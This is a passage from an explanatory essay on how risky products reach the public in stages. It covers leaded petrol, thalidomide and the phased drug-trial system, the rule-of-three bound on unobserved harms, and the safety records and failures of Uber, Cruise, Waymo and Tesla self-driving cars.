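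Kehoe's rule had a serious argument behind it, which an industry spokesman still made in 1975: nobody can ever be certain that a substance is absolutely safe, so requiring such proof would stop almost everything. That is a good objection to Touart's proposal taken literally. But nobody can be absolutely certain of a slow and diffuse harm either, so Kehoe's rule, which required proof of harm, had a similar fault. Nriagu adds that the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. If it was harmless, the company was right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the proof would take decades, during which the public carried the risk. Ethyl gained from the doubt and also paid for most of the research that might have removed it.

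### Patterson and the missing baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, set out to calculate the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept getting into his samples. The strict methods he developed to keep it out convinced him that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

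In 1965, Patterson published an estimate that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the pre-industrial level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about one two-thousandth of what city dwellers were breathing. Kehoe had measured typical levels and called them normal, but if Patterson was right, the typical person was already heavily exposed.

Kehoe had met this problem at the 1925 conference. To find people who could not have been exposed to leaded petrol, he had recruited men in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed it had never been sold. To his surprise, every man whose samples he had analysed was excreting lead. Edsall suspected a laboratory error, and Aub reported that his group had found no lead in amputated bones from 19 of 26 people. Kehoe's control animals had also absorbed lead, because cans of returned additive had been stacked in their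 room. The Columbus result would have occurred if either the samples or the men themselves were contaminated, and either way he had no unexposed group.

Patterson believed that ordinary exposure made people ill, but his figures did not prove it. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Direct evidence of harm came largely from researchers who tested children's intelligence, language and attention rather than waiting for symptoms such as convulsions. *What can the study of lead teach us about other toxicants?* (Needleman, 1990) reports effects on all three at blood lead levels as low as 15 micrograms per decilitre, less than a fifth of Kehoe's threshold.

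### Getting the lead out

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its first health-based limits on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing regulation without irrefutable evidence of harm, which overturned the Kehoe rule. The official who drafted the proposal still struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency issued its final rule in 1973, manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976.

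The car industry had a separate reason to move away from leaded petrol. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the catalyst. Drivers of these cars therefore needed unleaded petrol whether or not they believed that lead harmed children.

The withdrawal then produced evidence that nobody could collect while use was growing. In national surveys, average blood lead fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. The drop was far larger than most officials had expected, and it strengthened the case for the much deeper cuts of the 1980s. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

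The best-known recent estimate of the damage is McFarland, Hauer and Reuben's *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022). They took blood-lead measurements from national surveys that began in 1976, and used records of leaded petrol consumption to estimate childhood levels for people born earlier. They then used earlier studies of children to convert blood lead into lost IQ. By their estimate, Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. The loss was greatest among people born in the late 1960s, at nearly six points each.

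A heavy loss across the population seems well supported, but these figures for its size are rough. No national survey measured lead in blood before 1976, so the older half of the estimate rests on a statistical relationship. The conversion to IQ comes from observational studies, which have to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty and other influences on a child's development. The measured blood also contained lead from paint, pipes and food, so the total includes harm from those sources as well as from petrol.

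An average loss of 2.6 points also helps explain why correction was so slow. No parent or teacher could notice it in a particular child, and no doctor could have shown that exhaust fumes had caused it when the same child lived with lead paint. Everyone breathed some of the lead, so comparisons between towns usually lacked an unexposed group. By the time researchers had better instruments, refineries and engines depended on the additive, and replacing it would be prohibitively expensive, according to studies sponsored in the post-war years. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment, but in this case several experts had foreseen the harm in 1925. New York City's ban of more than three years could have provided a comparison, but only if somebody had planned one and followed children for much longer than the ban lasted.

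A harmful product can keep doing damage after production stops, even when governments act fairly quickly. Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty has ended almost all production, but old equipment and foam still leak CFCs, and some CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere. A 2022 assessment for the United Nations did not expect ozone to return to its 1980 level until around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

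## New medicines and exposure in stages

Leaded petrol went on general sale before its makers had any experimental data on its health effects. A new medicine now goes to a few dozen people, then several hundred, then a few thousand, before it reaches the public. In the United States, much of the legal force behind this sequence comes from a law Congress passed in 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had injured thousands of unborn children, nearly all of them in other countries.

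### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. The drug also relieved morning sickness, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, counts more than 10,000 children born with severe damage, often with shortened or missing limbs. No one will ever know the true number, because many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

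Doctors traced this harm in about four years, far sooner than anyone traced the effects of lead. The limb defects were rare and conspicuous, and they were visible within about eight months of the dose because thalidomide did its damage between about the 20th and 36th days after fertilisation. The cause was still easy to miss. When the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz first sent questionnaires to affected families, about 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, but half did when he asked about the drug by name, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicions on 15 November 1961, and the drug's withdrawal began that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion.

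The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the American market. A 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed manufacturer Richardson-Merrell's application, found the evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite constant pressure from the company. Her legal position was weaker than a modern reviewer's because, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, a company could start selling if the agency did not act within 60 days.

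But the law barely regulated clinical trials. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. The FDA did not know about the distribution and later had to organise a nationwide search for the remaining tablets. The agency links 17 American births of children with deformities to the drug. This "trial" exposed more people than most drugs' entire testing programmes do today, but it could yield very little information because no law required the doctors to record who had received the tablets or to check on those patients afterwards.

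The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* closed that gap. The government could now demand reports of animal tests before anyone gave a new drug to people. It could also require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug to other doctors. Investigators had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, except where they judged this "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. After approval, manufacturers had to record and report patients' experience with the drug. The government could suspend an approval immediately if it found an imminent hazard to public health.

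The law also ended approval by default and required "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. The evidence requirement is the best known, but it would have done little to stop thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It came from a separate campaign by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959. The thalidomide disaster revived his bill, which had been losing support.

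### From animals to the market

The table shows the stages a drug now goes through in the United States. The numbers of people come from *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research.

| Stage | People who take the drug | What it can detect | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | None | Strong toxic effects, and a rough guide to dose | The developer drops the drug, or the FDA refuses to allow human trials |
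| Phase I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Immediate side effects, and how much the body tolerates | The developer stops, or the FDA imposes a "clinical hold" |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Common side effects, and early signs of benefit | The same, or too little benefit to justify a larger trial |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients, for one to four years | Whether the drug works, and some less common or slower side effects | The same, often on the advice of an independent committee that sees interim results |
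| Approval | Nobody new | Gaps or errors in the evidence | The FDA refuses the application |
| Phase IV and monitoring after sale | Several thousand in studies, and everyone with a prescription | Rare and delayed harm | The FDA suspends or withdraws approval, or the maker withdraws the drug |

Before Phase I, the FDA has 30 days to review the animal data and the trial plan. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops a trial, if participants face an unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information about the dangers. Developers must report serious side effects during a trial, so the FDA does not have to wait for the final results.

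Most drugs fail somewhere in this sequence. By the FDA's figures, about 70% pass Phase I, 33% of those pass Phase II, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase III. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The rest never reach the public, many of them because they don't work well enough.

Animal testing, the first stage, can miss a drug's toxicity. Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. Mice turned out to be much less sensitive to it than rabbits or monkeys, and nobody fully understands why. Developers now test drugs on several species, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

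### The rule of three

Phase III trials provide most of the safety evidence for a new medicine, but a harm that does not appear in a trial of 3,000 people can still injure thousands of users.

Suppose that everyone who takes a drug has the same probability, p, of suffering a particular harm, independently of everyone else. The chance that one person escapes it is 1 − p, so the chance that all n people in a trial escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

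(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is approximately −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

When nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm, the rule of three estimates the upper bound on its risk as 3 divided by the number of participants. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for groups of more than 30. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers the harm, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could suffer a harm that nobody in the trial experienced.

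That figure is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. But if the harm affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of recording no cases, and about 1,000 of 10 million users would then suffer it. Lowering the ceiling to ten cases among 10 million users would take a trial of three million people with no cases. No developer could run a trial that large, so monitoring after sale has to find the rarest harms.

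Real trials usually justify less confidence than the formula suggests. Some participants take a placebo or an older drug, and if only 1,500 of the 3,000 take the new one, the upper bound doubles to 1 in 500. Each subgroup also has its own bound. If 60 pregnant women take the new drug, the bound for pregnant women is 1 in 20, and if none do, there is no bound for them. The calculation also covers only harms that appear before the trial ends and that somebody recognises.

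### Six volunteers dosed minutes apart

On 13 March 2006, a clinic at a London hospital gave six healthy young men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The clinic dosed the men minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first reacted before dosing the others. All six soon had a cytokine storm, a flood of the signals that immune cells use to cause inflammation, and needed intensive care. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

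Monkeys had tolerated the drug, and the developers set the starting dose at a fraction of the amount that seemed harmless in animals. But human immune cells responded far more strongly. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that the developers had done too few tests on human cells, and that the monkeys had released small amounts of the same inflammatory signals, which should have prompted more caution.

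*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* maintains that the trial had followed the accepted methods of the time. If so, compliance offered no more protection here than it did with the 737 MAX. Phase I limited the harm to six people, but waiting for the first man's reaction before dosing the others could have limited it to one. Dosing the other five so soon endangered them and added almost nothing to what his reaction would have shown.

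An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, including leaving enough time between the first doses to observe each volunteer. The European Medicines Agency adopted them and, in 2007, issued a guideline on first trials in people. It tightened the guideline after a volunteer died in a 2016 trial of another drug in Rennes, France. These changes add little delay, since waiting a day between the first and second volunteers hardly matters in a programme that takes years.

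### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In June 2000, the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach and gut damage. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. If the two groups were the same size, that is about 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and four with naproxen.

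VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial report suggested that naproxen was protective, but later evidence gave this theory little support. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports an analysis of 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, in which the odds of such disease were 3.58 times as high with high doses of Vioxx as with celecoxib, a similar drug. The odds ratio for naproxen, compared with having stopped taking such painkillers, was 1.14. The review calls this protection, although a ratio above one indicates higher odds of heart disease.

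Scientists urged the FDA to ask for another safety trial, but in April 2002 it settled for a warning on the label. The decisive evidence came in September 2004 from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented polyps. This trial did have a placebo group, and showed a higher risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month, more than four years after VIGOR, by which time over 80 million people had used it.

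The rule of three would not have helped, because it applies to harms that nobody in the trial suffers, and heart attacks are common among older people even without Vioxx. Doctors therefore had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one, which makes voluntary reporting by doctors and patients especially bad at revealing this kind of harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that voluntary reporting misses more than 90% of serious drug reactions overall. Detecting an increase in a common illness requires a comparison group. VIGOR had one, but its result was ambiguous, and Merck and the FDA were unwilling to act on it.

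Estimates of the damage vary widely. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate in November 2004 that a study he had worked on estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, a figure he considered extremely conservative. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), he also applied the risk levels from Merck's own trials to American users, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 cases. He thought 30% to 40% of these people had probably died, which would mean 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

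The 2026 study that gives the reporting figure also multiplies the 80 million users by APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to estimate that there may have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. This is probably much too high, because participants in APPROVe took Vioxx for a long time, while doctors also prescribed it for short-term pain. Graham's higher range has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it depends on how closely ordinary patients resembled those in the trials. But even his lowest figure would mean that monitoring after sale failed on a very large scale.

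### The cost of waiting

Longer testing also harms people. If a medicine would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it by two years for a larger trial would lead to 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented. That many people would die from an undetected harm if it were as common as the trial of 3,000 people could allow and every case were fatal. Families can often tell when a drug has killed someone, but seldom when getting it sooner would have saved someone, so a regulator is likely to receive more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

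Critics of the 1962 law pointed out that approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the following decade. They also argued that the cost of proving effectiveness raised prices, and that patients should be free to choose any drug that was safe. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked, so the fall in approvals does not measure the loss to patients, but it is hard to believe that all of those drugs were useless.

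Faster routes to approval exist for this reason. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, such as a laboratory measurement, that is expected to predict a benefit. A further trial is then meant to confirm the benefit. In February 2026, the agency announced that it would normally require one main trial for a new drug instead of two. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years were already approved on a single study. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, supported the change and expected it to matter mainly for common diseases.

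The second trial was usually meant to check that the benefit in the first was not a fluke, but it also added safety evidence. If two trials each give a drug to 3,000 people and nobody suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on the rate of that harm is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 after only one trial. The difference matters most for common diseases, where millions of people may take the drug soon after approval. Faster access therefore relies more on monitoring after sale, which failed with Vioxx.

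Thalidomide later returned to use as a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for a painful complication of leprosy. In the 1990s, AIDS activists who did not want to wait for trial results lobbied for access to it. When the FDA allowed its sale in 1998, doctors and patients had to register, and women had to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests. Vargesson describes such schemes as successful. But in Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

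### Risks to people who never took the drug

A drug's risks fall mainly on the person who takes it, so each stage can have a known number of participants who, unlike the neighbours of a chemical plant, can consent individually. Doctors can follow the participants and stop the treatment if something goes wrong. Thalidomide is a partial exception, because the children it injured had not chosen to take it, and the controls on its use today exist mainly to protect people other than the patient.

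The rule of three also assumes that one person's bad reaction does not make another's more likely. That is reasonable for most drugs, but not for a technology in which thousands of copies share a fault that one event can trigger in all of them at once. Proposals to stage AI releases by law would have to allow for this. Separately, a trial with 3,000 users provides a value of n for those users, but not for bystanders unless somebody counts and follows them too.

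## Self-driving cars on public roads

People who never ride in a self-driving car can still suffer from its faults. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share the street with it, often without knowing it is being tested, and nobody asks for their consent.

Developers say they have no adequate substitute for public roads. *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, a commentary from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, reports the case they made to a panel held by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, described a loop in which cars with human drivers collect sensor data from real traffic, engineers replay the difficult moments in simulators, and the revised software goes back on the road for checking. Chris Gerdes of Stanford University added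 that without the last step, researchers cannot know how wrong their simulators are.

The British government gave a similar reason in 2015. It expected developers to start in laboratories and on test tracks, but thought only real roads would supply enough variety. *Co-existence or displacement* (Marres, 2020) quotes a Jaguar Land Rover engineer who called predicting pedestrians' reactions "a massive challenge". If so, pedestrians are part of what the company is testing. Marres observed trials in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry, whose organisers had promised to study how the cars would coexist with other people. She found that they studied only narrow interactions between cars and other road users, and often closed the streets during the tests. Closing a street protects the public, but it also removes much of the unpredictability that road tests were meant to provide.

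### 275 million miles

Even on open roads, safety takes a very long time to demonstrate. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three, which puts the upper bound on a risk at 3/n after n trials without a failure, gives the answer if each mile counts as one trial:

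n ≈ 3/p = 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

To show that self-driving cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are much more common, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

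Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 4,488 cars in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Driving non-stop at the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed, they would cover 275 million miles in less than four months. But Waymo has that many cars because it already sells rides, so the public is exposed to the risk while Waymo gathers the evidence.

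The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out this assumption. Developers change their software all the time, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Restarting is too strict if an update only repairs a known fault, but nobody can be sure in advance that it does nothing else. Correcting a product after release therefore makes its earlier record less useful as proof of its safety.

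### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that the car had not recognised her as a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the failure in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

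The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

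With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that Herzberg was in the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator received no alert during the delay. By the time it ended, braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had designed the system to slow the car only gradually in that situation. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

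The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber originally had two employees in each car but removed the second less than five months before the crash. It told investigators that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Its competitor Cruise still used two employees per car (Fortune, 2019).

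Uber already had evidence that its operators were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed footage from cameras inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But it rarely checked footage, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this operator's footage. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

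The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber stopped testing the next day and made extensive changes. It removed the braking delay, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and retuned its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Uber could have learned most of this without a death. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training included dummies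 that did so.

Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the NTSB found in November 2019 that any other company could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. California required a permit, trained operators and earlier testing under controlled conditions. The NTSB did not present California's rules as a model because nobody had measured whether they worked. One California rule required companies to report how often the software handed control back to the operator. Safety engineers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk had pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when handing over control would be safer.

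### What Cruise left out

California's permits did not prevent the next major failure. In early 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, was running 30 cars in San Francisco at night with nobody inside. According to The Conversation, the cars had blocked fire engines, held up buses and stopped in groups in the middle of the road. Firefighters once had to smash a car's windscreen to make it stop. The city's transport officials wanted deployments to start small and expand in steps, with time to assess each one. In August, a state commission instead allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

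In June 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, along with serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but require a human to supervise. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. The order made it much harder for a crash to go unnoticed, but it has two large gaps. Companies do not have to report incidents that don't involve a crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine. They also do not have to report how far their cars have driven, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

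On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a routine pull-over. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written report to NHTSA left it out. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging, hoping that the video would show it.

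The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them for a software update. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

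Cruise's cameras recorded the accident, its engineers could correct the fault, and the state had the power to stop the cars. Uber had lacked adequate safeguards on the road, but Cruise lost its permits because it failed to inform regulators. A regulator that depends on the operator for evidence can act quickly only if the operator is candid, and Cruise had a strong reason to withhold information because it was about to expand into other cities.

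### Waymo's gradual expansion

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has expanded more cautiously. It tested cars without drivers in Phoenix from 2017, opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, and then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. It did not carry paying passengers on freeways until November 2025. Releasing the service in stages, by place and type of road, allows Waymo to withdraw from one kind of road while it continues to serve others.

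Waymo also has the best safety record of the companies in this section. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had (with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%), and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In November 2026, Waymo still maintained that it did much better than comparable human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

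The researchers compared Waymo cars with ordinary drivers in the same cities. They took the drivers' crashes mainly from police records, and adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most and for unreported crashes. This is a fair way to test whether replacing average drivers with Waymo cars would reduce injuries. But average drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. The researchers also worked for Waymo, although much of the crash data is public.

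A large reduction in injuries on city streets seems likely, but the study cannot establish a reduction in deaths. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of an improvement. Koopman, a critic of the industry, has long argued that companies need far more miles before they can claim to save lives. The study's miles also predate the public freeway service, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

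A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. The Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. One car stopped, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo installed new software on every affected car by November 2025 and formally recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations took place after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the NTSB is separately investigating how the cars behave around school buses. Both agencies are also investigating a January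 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

The pattern was similar on freeways. Some Waymo cars had driven past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars over the fault, according to Dent's (2026) *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The company had paused its freeway service but resumed it that summer. In November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three more cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then halted freeway trips nationwide and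 recalled its whole fleet. Announcing the recall on 20 November, it said that nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on a remedy.

Between the two freeway recalls, Waymo's fleet grew by more than 15%. Boeing had also kept adding aircraft to the 737 MAX fleet while it rewrote the software. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because its known fault had killed nobody and it could keep its cars off the roads where the fault mattered. But Waymo should have resumed freeway service only with good evidence that the repair worked, and the November incidents suggest that its evidence was not good enough.

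### One fault in thousands of cars

In a traditional recall, the manufacturer asks owners to take their cars to a workshop, and many never do. Waymo can update the software in all its cars remotely. In the second of its November 2026 recalls, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, it finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall on 19 November. Few other products that can kill people can be repaired so quickly. If no repair exists yet, the company can still change where it allows the cars to drive.

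Running the same software in every car also spreads faults. When one human driver misunderstands a road closure, other drivers are no more likely to do so, but when one self-driving car makes a mistake, every car with the same software is liable to make it in similar conditions. A flawed update can also give thousands of cars a new fault within days, unless the company tries it on a few cars first. The school-bus case shows that a company can install a repair in all its cars long before anybody knows whether it works.

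Mileage figures can hide such faults, because a million miles driven away from school buses provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave near one. Waymo also issued a recall after one of its cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Tesla sells driver-assistance software directly to its customers, who must watch the road and remain legally responsible for driving. It collects data from their journeys, which cover far more roads than any company's own test fleet, and sends updates to their cars. But its test drivers are members of the public who lack the training Uber gave its operators, and even those operators became complacent.

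In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running the company's Autopilot software, failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. Tesla then described Autopilot as being in "a public beta phase". Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* reports that Brown had used Autopilot for about 37.5 minutes of a 40-minute journey and had kept his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. Investigators established that the car had not detected the lorry, but could not tell from the data why.

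Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a critic that universal use of Autopilot would have prevented about half a million of the world's more than one million annual road deaths. He had no proper comparison group, because people tended to use Autopilot on major roads, in new and expensive cars, with a human ready to take over, while the worldwide total included motorcyclists and pedestrians on some of the most dangerous roads.

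In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. It delivered the fix as a remote update, which could change the warnings in every car overnight but still relied on drivers to pay attention to them. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system appeared to play a part. The agency immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

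NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla product that still requires supervision despite its name. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into crashes in poor visibility, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later, it opened another into reports that the software had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The second inquiry covered about 2.9 million cars.

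Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 Musk announced the first rides there without an employee in the car. The service uses a version of the software in customers' cars, but those cars' record is weak evidence that the software is safe without supervision, because a person was supposed to catch its mistakes. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the company's written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders often cannot tell what happened.

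### Who learns from the tests

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science and technology policy, wrote about Brown's death in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. He asks who is learning from self-driving cars, what they are learning and how. The companies' software improves with every journey, but regulators, rival firms and people on the street may learn very little. He calls this the "privatization of learning" and contrasts it with aviation, where investigators share the lessons of each crash with the whole industry. He therefore wants companies to share their data.

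The companies have some reason to refuse to share their data, since it is expensive to collect and would help their competitors. But a school district would get much more use from an explanation of how a car ended up passing a school bus than a rival would, and the explanation is worth much less to the rival than the raw sensor recordings. Since Stilgoe wrote, NHTSA's reporting order has made public some of what is learned. People could learn as much from near misses as from crashes, without anyone being hurt, but information about near misses remains largely private.

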